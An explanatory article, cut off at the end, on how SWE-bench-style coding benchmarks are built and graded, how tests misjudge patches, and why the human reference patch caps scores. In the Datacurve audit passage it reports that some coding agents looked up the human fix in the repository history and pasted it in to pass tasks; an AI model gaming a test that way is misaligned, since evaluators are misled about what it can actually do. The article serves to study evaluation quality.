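# Benchmark saturation for coding agents: why tests built on human reference patches stop measuring capability

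## How a SWE-bench task is built and graded

SWE-bench is a benchmark for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and repair software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Each SWE-bench task recreates a real problem reported in an open-source project. The agent has to change the project's code to fix the problem, and a program grades the change by running tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this design and reported that the best model tested solved 1.96% of the tasks. Two later versions, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, keep the scoring rule but use a different selection of tasks. Models' scores on Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

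A repository contains a software project's files and the record of every past change to them. An issue is a written ticket in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. A patch is a text file that lists the lines to add and remove in each file. A pull request is a developer's proposal to change the repository, which the project's maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code and checks the result against the expected one. A coding agent is a language model plus a harness, the software that lets it read files, run commands and submit a patch.

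### From a merged pull request to a task

Every task in the original benchmark began as a merged pull request. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a simple example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user found that the function `kernS`, which turns a string into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The pull request that fixed the crash also added a line to the project's tests that checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`.

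To turn such a pull request into a task, Jimenez and colleagues split its changes by file path. Changes to files with a word like "test" or "testing" in the path become the test patch. The rest become the reference patch (most papers call it the gold patch), which contains only the human fix. The team also records the base commit, the state of the repository just before the pull request, so that anyone can restore the code with the bug still in it. The task description is the text of the issue and can include comments posted on it before the pull request's first commit. Later comments are excluded because they might give away the solution.

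Next comes a trial run. The builders install the old code, apply the test patch, run the tests and save the results. Then they apply the reference patch and run the same tests again. Comparing the two logs gives the lists that all later grading depends on:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail before the reference patch and pass after it. They check that the problem has gone away. In the SymPy example this is the test with the new `kernS` line.
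- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both times. They check that nothing else broke.

Grading excludes tests that fail both before and after the reference patch is applied. It also excludes tests that pass before the patch and fail after it, so any test that the human fix broke is not counted.

Jimenez and colleagues also used the trial run to filter candidates. They discarded any where the code would not install, a patch would not apply, or no test went from failing to passing. They also discarded those whose tests call functions or classes introduced in the human fix, reasoning that an agent could not guess the names. Of the 93,139 pull requests they had collected from 12 Python repositories, 11,407 were merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests, and 2,294 of those remained after the trial run.

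The reference patch passes every listed test in every task because the lists record which tests pass once that patch is applied. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*, the manual for the official grading program, describes how users can check their installation by entering "gold" where the agent's patches would normally go, which runs the program on the reference patches. This design is useful because, as Anthropic explains in its advice to people who write such tests, a known solution that passes proves that the task is solvable and that the grading is set up correctly.

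### What the agent sees, and how its patch is graded

The agent gets the repository at the base commit and the text of the issue, but not the reference patch or the new tests. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, highlight the withheld tests as a difference from older benchmarks for automatic program repair, which supplied tests that expose the bug. In SWE-bench the agent has to work out the correct behaviour from the issue, much as a developer does with a bug report.

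How the agent works on a task depends a good deal on the harness. The research group Epoch AI describes a simple one in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes one action, sees the output and then takes the next. It has a command line, a file editor and a tool for applying patches, plus a limit on how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) it can use. It works inside a Docker container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the project's dependencies. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the repository's later history, because that history contains the human fix. It runs 484 of the 500 Verified tasks, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines.

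A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the public Pro tasks with a harness that offers only a command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own Codex. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% and 50.7%, respectively. To address this, the official SWE-bench leaderboard has a separate ranking in which every model runs in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. People use these terms inconsistently. Many call the harness a "scaffold", but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the scaffold as the model's instructions and tool descriptions and the harness as the loop that runs the model. An "evaluation harness" is a different thing, the program that runs and grades the tasks.

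Once the agent has submitted its patch, grading takes these steps:

1. Reset the repository to the base commit and install it.
2. Apply the test patch, which puts the hidden tests in place.
3. Apply the agent's patch.
4. Run the test files that the test patch touches.
5. Look up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the results.

If the agent's patch still does not apply after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting, the task scores 0. A listed test that is missing from the results counts as a failure.

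Write *F* for the fail-to-pass tests of task *i* and *P* for its pass-to-pass tests. The score of a patch *p* on that task is then

$$s_i(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F_i \cup P_i \text{ passes with } p \text{ applied} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the resolve rate over *N* tasks is the mean

$$R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(p_i).$$

SWE-bench gives no partial credit. The median task in the original benchmark has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 scores the same as an empty patch. Jimenez and colleagues label near misses, such as "Breaking Resolved" for that patch and "Partially Resolved" for one that breaks nothing but passes only some of the fail-to-pass tests. The resolve rate counts none of them.

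An agent's patch must pass every required test, but it need not look like the reference patch or even change the same files. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (2025) examined the 71 Verified tasks whose reference patch changes more than one file. Ten leading systems from late 2024 had together solved 29 of them, and in 20 of those, at least one successful patch changed only one file. In one scikit-learn task, the human fix changed two files, and four of the systems passed all the tests without changing either.

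### Three versions of the benchmark

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how autonomous its models were becoming, but found that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to skill. To create a cleaner version, called Verified, it had 93 software developers who knew Python review 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 from any one of them removed the task, which eliminated 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI concedes that the filter was probably overzealous, though this seems reasonable for the sake of a cleaner set. From the remaining tasks, it included as many of the long ones as it could, then chose others at random to reach 500. Verified kept SWE-bench's rule for passing a task.

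Scale AI built a new benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), to be harder and less familiar to models. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of these, 731 are public, 276 come from startups' private code, and 858 are kept secret so that Scale AI can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

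Deng and colleagues build tasks much as the original SWE-bench does, but they start from two consecutive commits instead of a pull request. Changes to test files become the test patch, and the rest becomes the reference patch. They run the tests several times with the human solution in place and drop the task unless the tests pass every time. People then check each fail-to-pass test and remove any that are irrelevant to the task or too broad.

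Pro differs most in the information it gives the agent. Many of its tasks ask for new features, and the tests for a new feature call functions by the names the original developer chose. Jimenez and colleagues had discarded such tasks, but Deng and colleagues keep them and provide the names. Each task has a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, an "interface" that gives the names and locations of the functions the tests expect. In one task, the agent has to add Google Books as a data source to Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. The agent is told to include a function called `stage_from_google_books`, which file it belongs in, and that it takes an ISBN and returns true or false, but has to work out how to write it.

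In a test with a cap on cost, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent has to guess at details. That surely explains much of it, but a list of requirements also makes a task easier by saying what to build, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

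### How large the tasks are

| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2023 | August 2024 | September 2025 |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 1,865 (731 public) |
| Repositories | 12 | 12 | 41 (11 public) |
| Lines changed by the reference patch, mean | 32.8 | 14.3 | 107.4 |
| Files changed by the reference patch, mean | 1.7 | 1.25 | 4.1 |

The Verified averages in the table come from *SWE-Proof* (2026), and the others come from the papers that introduced each benchmark. The averages for the original SWE-bench somewhat overstate the size of a typical patch, because a few very large patches raise them (the largest changes 5,888 lines). The median reference patch changes about 15 lines, usually inside one function. According to *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), 83% of the original tasks involve a single file.

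Verified is smaller still. In 429 of its 500 tasks the reference patch changes one file, and by Deng and colleagues' count 161 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. The developers who reviewed the tasks for OpenAI also estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, set those estimates beside the size of the fix:

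| Estimated time | Share of Verified tasks | Lines changed, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The time estimates are probably too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix four tasks from the shortest group, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Three of the four took longer than estimated, though four tasks are far too few to correct the estimates. The estimates also assume that the engineer finds the solution, and OpenAI expects that a typical engineer would solve fewer than 100% of the tasks.

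Brand and Denain attribute the tasks' small size to how they were chosen. Merged pull requests that include tests tend to be contained bug fixes, and reviewers who remove unclear issues also remove much of the open-ended work. As a result, 87% of Verified tasks are bug fixes, and nearly half come from the web framework Django.

Pro's builders, by contrast, excluded any fix of under ten lines. Pro's tasks are larger as a result, but how much larger depends on which ones are counted. *SWE-Proof* finds a mean of 145.5 changed lines in tasks from three Pro repositories, while *SWE-Touch* (2026) finds 361.0 in a selected set of 25 tasks. Lines of code are also only a rough guide to difficulty. *SWE-Proof* translates tasks into formal specifications, which are mathematical statements of what the repaired code must do. Its Pro specifications cover slightly fewer functions per task than its Verified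 ones (1.22 against 1.41 with one of its tools). A typical Pro patch makes one change in behaviour and applies it in many places in the code, but only a few of those places affect what the tests check.

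## Passing the tests and being correct

SWE-bench counts a task as solved when the agent's patch passes all the required tests. Researchers call such a patch *plausible*. A patch is *correct* if the patched program does what the issue asks on every input and everything else still works. A patch *matches the reference* if it makes the same change as the human fix.

The reference patch passes the tests by construction, and benchmark builders assume it is correct because the project's maintainers merged it. Other patches can pass the tests and be wrong, or be correct and fail them.

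### One bug, four patches

Take an invented example. A blogging program has a function that returns the tags to show under a post:

```python
def show_tags(tags):
    return list(tags)
```

A user opens an issue: "If I enter a tag twice, it appears twice. Each tag should appear once." A developer changes the last line of `show_tags` to `return sorted(set(tags))`, which removes duplicates and sorts the tags alphabetically. The pull request adds the fail-to-pass test, which checks that `show_tags(["sql", "css", "sql"])` returns `["css", "sql"]`. The pass-to-pass test is older and checks that `show_tags(["css", "sql"])` returns both tags in the same order.

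Here are four ways to write the new line:

| The function returns | Passes the tests | Correct | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(tags))` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `sorted(dict.fromkeys(tags))` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `sorted({t.lower() for t in tags})` | Yes | No | No |
| `list(dict.fromkeys(tags))` | No | Yes | No |

The patch with `lower()` turns every tag into lower case, so a post about NASA is now tagged "nasa". Both tests use only lower-case tags, so neither catches this. The patch in the last row removes duplicates and keeps the tags in the order the writer chose. It returns `["sql", "css"]` and fails because the test requires alphabetical order, which the issue never mentioned. This patch is arguably a better fix than the reference, which changes the writer's order.

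A computer can check whether a patch passes the tests, but deciding whether it is correct takes judgement. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) looked for wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks similar to SWE-bench's. Language models judged each patch without seeing the tests or the reference patch, and the study counted a patch as wrongly accepted only if a counterexample confirmed the fault. Two authors then checked 15 of these patches without knowing the verdicts. One judged 10 incorrect and the other judged 12 incorrect.

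### Plausible patches in automated program repair

Researchers in automated program repair, which uses software to fix bugs, encountered this problem years before language models could fix bugs. Many of their systems relied on trial and error. GenProg, one of the best known, took a program with at least one failing test and deleted pieces of code or copied them from elsewhere in the program until every test passed. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

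In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. They ran each patched program on the original test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. They then analysed every patch that passed and, for each one they judged wrong, wrote a new test that exposed the fault.

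| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed only two of the 105 bugs. Most of its other patches did not even produce the right output on the test inputs. GenProg accepted them because the test scripts often checked only whether the program had exited normally. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts never checked the output.

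Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality. Often the test that triggered a bug was the only one that used the affected feature, so removing the feature made the test pass. One libtiff bug was a faulty check against integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

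Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to show how little a plausible patch proved. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other systems. They also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and the new tests, and it found 13 new patches, all wrong. When they added tests to catch those too, it found none, so better tests made the evaluation of GenProg more accurate but did not help it repair any bugs.

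*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how such patches do on tests the repair system has not used. Smith and colleagues called the failures overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model that does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The experiment needed two independent test suites for every program, so they used 998 buggy versions of six homework programs from an introductory C course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment's requirements. Smith and colleagues created the other mostly by running KLEE, a tool that generates tests by analysing a program, on the instructor's solutions.

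Given the instructor's tests, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) each found patches for almost 60% of the programs they tried. The median patch passed 75% of the tests in the other suite. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the repairs were at least as likely to break something as to fix something.

One student's function was supposed to return the median of three numbers but failed when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg used the KLEE tests to produce a patch that returns the third number in most cases where the second is smaller than the first. For 6, 2 and 8, the patched function returns 8 instead of 6. But only one of the six KLEE tests has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median. The patched function passed all six tests but failed more of the instructor's tests than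 the student's original.

Patches built with the KLEE tests generally overfitted much more than those built with the instructor's tests. This may be because the instructor wrote tests from the requirements while KLEE generated them from one particular solution, but the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of having a human rather than a machine write the tests. The students overfitted to the instructor's tests too. The programs were 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact percentages probably mean little for large projects.

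Unlike GenProg, which could try thousands of edits against the tests used to evaluate it, a SWE-bench agent never sees the fail-to-pass tests, so it cannot search for a patch that exploits them. It can still pass with a wrong patch if the tests check too little. Martinez and Franch found that academic teams from software engineering usually report how many of their passing patches are correct, while papers written for an AI audience report only how many pass. The leaderboards do not check correctness beyond the tests either.

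### Why a pull request's tests are poor judges

A developer who adds a test to a pull request usually knows what the fix looks like. The test checks that the reported bug is gone and fails if it comes back. Reviewers also read the code, so the test does not have to catch every wrong fix. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch of purposes, because developers write these tests to verify one specific patch, while a benchmark needs tests that separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones.

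As a result, some tests are too weak. They may never run part of the code that the fix affects, or may run it only on inputs for which a wrong patch happens to give the right answer. Qi and colleagues pointed out that a thin test suite may be good enough for human developers, who understand the wider program and want to get the fix right. It is much less reliable when passing is all that counts. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, about a fifth of the patches that had passed now failed.

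Other tests are too strict because they require details of the human fix that nobody asked for. In one SWE-Bench Pro task described by VentureBeat, the developer had reorganised a private helper function (one intended only for use inside the project). An agent solved the problem by writing the same logic directly where the program needed it, but its patch failed because the tests tried to import a name that existed only in the developer's version. OpenAI also found tests in Verified that reject correct fixes, even though developers had screened the benchmark's tasks for this fault.

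Tests that reject more wrong patches can also reject more correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured how well tests written by AI systems distinguish correct patches from wrong ones on 619 tasks, some of them from Pro. The system whose tests rejected the most wrong patches (88.57%) accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

### How grading errors change a score

Call each run of an agent on a task a trial, and suppose that someone knows which trials produced a correct patch. Let *t* be the share of all trials with a correct patch, *a* the share in which the tests accept a wrong patch, and *b* the share in which they reject a correct one. The tests then accept *t* − *b* correct patches and *a* wrong ones, so the observed pass rate *o* is

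$$o = t + a - b.$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out in the average score. When both are 10%, the score is exactly right even though the tests give the wrong result in one trial in five.

The formula works only if *a* and *b* are shares of all trials. Many studies instead report conditional rates: the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, α, and the share of correct patches that they reject, β. Since *a* = α(1 − *t*) and *b* = β*t*, the same pass rate is

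$$o = (1-\beta)\,t + \alpha\,(1-t).$$

It is easy to confuse the two kinds of rate, and doing so can change the result a lot.

### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In May 2026 Datacurve, a startup that sells coding data, published an audit of Pro's grading along with its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve picked 30 Pro tasks at random and had 10 agent configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch really solved the problem. That design allows for 900 trials, though Noqta, a technology site, reports that the audit had 789.

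VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, with an overall error rate of 32%. The first two figures are almost certainly shares of all trials, since they add up to 32.5%. Many reports instead treat them as conditional rates, meaning that the tests misjudged 8.5% of the wrong patches and 24% of the correct ones. The overall error rate would then be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%, so that reading is possible only if someone arrived at the 32% by wrongly adding the two rates.

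On this reading, Pro's tests understated the agents' true pass rate by 24 − 8.5 = 15.5 percentage points. The conditional rates depend on the true pass rate. If it were 60%, for example, 1,000 trials would divide like this:

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Wrong patch | 85 | 315 | 400 |
| Total | 445 | 555 | 1,000 |

The observed pass rate would be 44.5%. The tests would reject 240 of the 600 correct patches, or 40%, and accept 85 of the 400 wrong ones, or about 21%. These error rates are much higher than the 24% and 8.5% that a reader would infer from the usual wording.

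The difference also matters for comparing agents. If the error rates in the table applied equally to every agent, a true lead of 10 points would appear as about 4. With conditional rates of 24% and 8.5%, it would appear as almost 7. The rates surely vary between agents, so these numbers only illustrate how much grading errors can shrink the gaps between scores.

The audit's figures are uncertain because it sampled only thirty tasks, and one over-strict test can reject correct patches from every agent that attempts the task. If the wrong rejections all fell on a few tasks, the margin of error on the 24% would be about 15 percentage points either way. Datacurve also had a commercial reason to find fault with Pro, and the same audit put DeepSWE's errors at only 0.3% and 1.1%. However, Datacurve published its tasks and the records of the agents' runs, so others can check its verdicts.

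The judge is another source of error. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared the verdicts of three model judges with the test results for 35 agents on 250 Verified tasks. Among patches that failed the tests for the same task, the judges approved those from the stronger half of agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Datacurve tested frontier models, so a judge with the same leniency toward stronger agents would have inflated its 24%.

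However, that study counts a judge as mistaken whenever it approves a patch that failed the tests, and sometimes the judge may be right and the tests wrong. The judges approved failed patches most often on tasks that no other agent had solved. Overly strict tests would produce this pattern, because they can make a task nearly impossible to pass, but so would tasks that are hard to judge. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. That estimate makes a large error rate more believable, but it does not confirm Datacurve's numbers because it counts tasks instead of trials.

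Datacurve also found that agents had copied some of their passing patches. Pro's containers included each repository's full history, which contained the human fix. In more than 12% of the reviewed Pro trials for each of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the agent looked up the fix and pasted it into its patch. These trials made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did this. A copied patch is as correct as the reference, so even a perfect test suite would pass it.

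## Why the reference patch fixes the top of the scale

A resolve rate can show that an agent's patches pass the same tests as the human fixes, but it can never show that they are better. Three features of SWE-bench's design produce this limit:

1. Builders admit a task only if its reference patch passes the tests.
2. A patch earns full credit on a task or none.
3. Once a patch passes, nothing else about it earns credit.

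Let $g_i$ be the reference patch for task *i*. The admission rule guarantees that $s_i(g_i) = 1$ on every task, and no patch can score above 1. For the patches $p_1, \dots, p_N$ of any agent, therefore,

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(p_i) \le 1 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(g_i) = R(g).$$

The reference patches score 100%, and an agent can match that score but not beat it. An agent whose patches are all more thorough than the human ones gets the same 100% as an agent whose patches barely pass. Sometimes a better patch fails, like the one in the blogging example that kept the tags in the writer's order and scored 0.

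### Letting the reference fail

SWE-bench counts only tests that the human fix passes, so the human fix always gets a perfect score. If someone instead wrote the tests from a description of the correct behaviour, without looking at the human fix, some human fixes would probably fail. If the human fixes passed on 90% of the tasks, an agent could score up to 10 percentage points higher.

Something like this happened to HumanEval, an older benchmark of short Python problems. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) compared HumanEval's reference solutions with newly written ones on automatically generated inputs and found 18 defects, affecting 11% of the problems. Ten solutions had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function for recognising valid dates rejected 12-31-1999. On the stricter tests, the original human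 solutions would have scored about 89%, so a model could have outscored them by up to about 11 points.

That kind of room rarely lasts, because benchmark users treat a failing reference as a fault in the task. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) dropped two of 542 problems from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar benchmark, because their own reference solutions failed the hidden tests. Companies have also left out Verified tasks that do not run reliably on their machines. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The causes are usually mundane, such as a test that needs network access, and Epoch AI estimates that its own 16 exclusions barely affect scores. But removing a task because the human fix fails also removes that failure from the human's score.

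Benchmarks admit a task only if the reference patch passes its tests, because a failure means that either the human fix or the test is wrong, and it takes an investigation to find out which. This rule guards against broken tasks, but it also gives the reference a perfect score.

Newer benchmarks still require the reference solution to get full marks, even when they abandon the developers' tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 tasks that engineers wrote from scratch for software projects they know well. The graders check what the software does through its public interface, and for 35 tasks the builders also supply a different valid solution that must pass. A task still will not build unless the reference scores exactly 1.00. Yu and colleagues applied the same rule when they strengthened Verified's tests, which made them harder for agents. They instructed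 the AI system writing the new tests to adjust any that the reference failed until the reference passed, so the human fix still scores 100%.

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that benchmark builders judge correctness by independent descriptions of behaviour instead of a single reference solution. It suggests property tests, which check a rule that should hold for every input, and comparisons with several different implementations. The paper slightly overstates the problem when it describes SWE-bench as grading closeness to the reference, since SWE-bench's grader runs tests and never compares code. Still, the proposal would help graders accept correct patches that the current tests reject. It would let agents score higher than the human fix only if builders also kept the tasks on which the human fix fails.

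### Giving partial credit

Replacing all-or-nothing grading with partial credit changes little at the top of the scale. Vrdoljak and colleagues divide each task into weighted criteria, ten in the median task, with weights that add up to 1. A patch that misses an essential criterion has its score capped, for example at 0.60, and a patch that breaks certain rules, such as the ban on editing the project's own tests, gets 0. The reference patch still gets the maximum score of 1, so no other patch can score higher.

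They ran seven models five times on each task:

| Model | Runs with full credit | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2% |

Pass/fail grading would put the bottom four models between 1% and 4%. Partial credit spreads them out and puts Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. It does not separate the top two models, whose scores are not statistically significantly different.

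Close to the ceiling, partial credit actually uses up the scale faster. Let *f* be the share of runs with full credit and *c* the average credit on the rest. The score is *f* + (1 − *f*)*c*, so the distance to the ceiling is

$$(1 - f)(1 - c).$$

Claude Opus 5.5's incomplete runs scored about 0.55 on average. If a later agent got full credit on 95% of its runs and 0.55 on the others, it would be 5 points below the ceiling under pass/fail grading but 2.25 points below under partial credit.

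### Counting cost, time and quality

Agents with similar scores can differ a great deal in how many steps and how much time they take. In the same experiment, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps and 36 minutes per run, and Claude Opus 5.5 took 160 steps and 80 minutes. Vrdoljak and colleagues report these figures alongside the score, which does not include them.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that such measurements keep a benchmark useful after accuracy scores level off. They studied CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the code behind published research and report the results. On a corrected 39-task version, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at a high effort setting both got 38 right, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Agents with equal scores can also have different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but the outcomes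 differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

Even the way a model solves an easy task contains information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used past results to simulate saturation. The researchers picked tasks that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, then collected transcripts (full records of a model's reasoning, messages and commands) of later models solving them. A language model compared the transcripts in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how well each later model would do on harder tasks.

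These predictions had 5.3 times less error than predictions from the saturated scores alone, which did not distinguish the models. In coding, which included some SWE-bench tasks, much of the information was in the models' reasoning. Hiding it raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, while hiding the commands and their output made no real difference. This limits the method, since companies do not consistently release the reasoning of their closed models. The method can also fail when a new kind of model appears. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025.

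Giving no credit beyond passing is a choice about what to score, since agent runs also produce much more information, such as costs and transcripts. On SWE-bench, though, this information does little to help compare agents with humans, because the benchmark includes only the developer's patch, with no record of the hours spent or the approaches that failed. Evaluators can use costs and transcripts to rank two agents that both score 100%, but not to show that either one is better than the developer.

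That requires measuring people on the same scale. Nadgir and colleagues did so in a small experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with an agent. Working with an agent cut the time by more than half, and the true effect is probably larger because a fifth of the attempts without an agent hit the three-hour limit. The experiment did not time agents working alone, so it doesn't show whether they would be faster than a person, but measuring time at least makes it possible for an agent to score better than one.

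### The reference, the engineer and the ceiling

On SWE-bench, the reference score is what the collected human fixes get. The human baseline is what a typical engineer would get with the same issue text, tools and number of attempts. The ceiling is the highest score that the scoring rule allows. Reading 100% as "human level" confuses these three quantities.

The three are easier to tell apart on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the relevant fields average about 70%, while leading models score 85–88%.

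| | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key or reference patches | 100% | 100% |
| Human baseline | About 70% | Not known |
| Ceiling | 100% | 100% |

GPQA can show models ahead of human experts because the experts score well below the answer key. Verified could do the same if someone gave its tasks to a good sample of engineers. METR's timing exercise is the closest to such a trial, but it covered only six tasks. Brand and Denain point out that METR did not specify how well its engineers knew the projects. Their familiarity matters a lot because, as Romero and colleagues note, any claim about "human level" depends on which humans took the test.

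The reference score is a poor substitute for a baseline because it pools the work of many specialists. People who knew Django fixed the Django bugs, and people who knew symbolic mathematics fixed SymPy. Suppose an engineer who works on Django would solve 95% of the Django tasks and 70% of the others. Django accounts for nearly half of Verified, so this engineer would score about 82%. An agent that scored 90% would beat the engineer by about 8 points but still be 10 points below the reference.

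The developers also worked under easier conditions. They could ask the person who reported the bug what was wrong, and they could revise a patch after a reviewer criticised it. The benchmark also contains only pull requests that maintainers merged, so abandoned attempts never count as failures. Selecting successes this way would raise anyone's score. If Vrdoljak and colleagues had counted only the best of each model's five runs on a task, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 80.9% instead of 67.3%.

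The reference patch is still a sensible standard for a single task, because the project's maintainers reviewed and merged it. But an agent can score below 100% and still do better than almost any individual engineer would.

### While agents are far from the ceiling

A ceiling has little effect on the ranking of agents that score far below it, as when the best model solved only 1.96% of SWE-bench. Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators, defended it with a similar argument on Hacker News in April 2026. Press agreed that SWE-bench Verified was saturated at 93.9%, the score an Anthropic model had reached, but wrote that anyone below that number "still has more room for growth". Press also said that every benchmark eventually saturates, which is why the SWE-bench team had already started on new ones. When Jimenez and colleagues, including Press, introduced SWE-bench in 2023, they complained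 that existing benchmarks were saturated.

Later scores support Press on the weaker models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three models with 70.7%, 77.6% and 81.6% on Verified. The lowest and highest scores differ by about 55 of the 500 tasks, too many to put down to chance. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion sensibly argued that a model at 90% is surely better than one at 40%, but that 93% against 90% is little evidence of a difference, because nobody can separate reasoning from recall at that level.

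The objection is therefore right about ranking weaker agents, but the ceiling applies to each task separately. An agent that solves 40% of the tasks already has the maximum score on each task it solved, and gets no extra credit if some of those patches improve on the human fix. At every level, the resolve rate measures how often an agent reaches the reference standard on these tasks, not how far it exceeds that standard.

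As agents approach the top of the scale, this missing information becomes a practical problem. The tasks an agent fails provide an upper bound on estimates of its capability, and a saturated benchmark has few such tasks left. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) gives an example from METR's time-horizon tests, which estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. By early 2026, leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval extending up to 60 hours.

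Item response theory, a standard way of modelling test results, shows why the upper limit disappears. It assigns each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty $b_i$, and in its simplest form the chance of success is $1/(1 + e^{-(\theta - b_i)})$. For an agent that solves every task, the probability of that result is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b_i)}},$$

which keeps rising as θ rises. A perfect score makes low abilities implausible but fits every sufficiently high ability about equally well. An agent slightly better than the tasks require and one vastly better would look the same.

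### The condition for headroom above the human

Let *M* be the highest possible score on some criterion and $S_{\text{ref}}$ the score of the reference on the same criterion. The room above the human fix is

$$H = M - S_{\text{ref}}.$$

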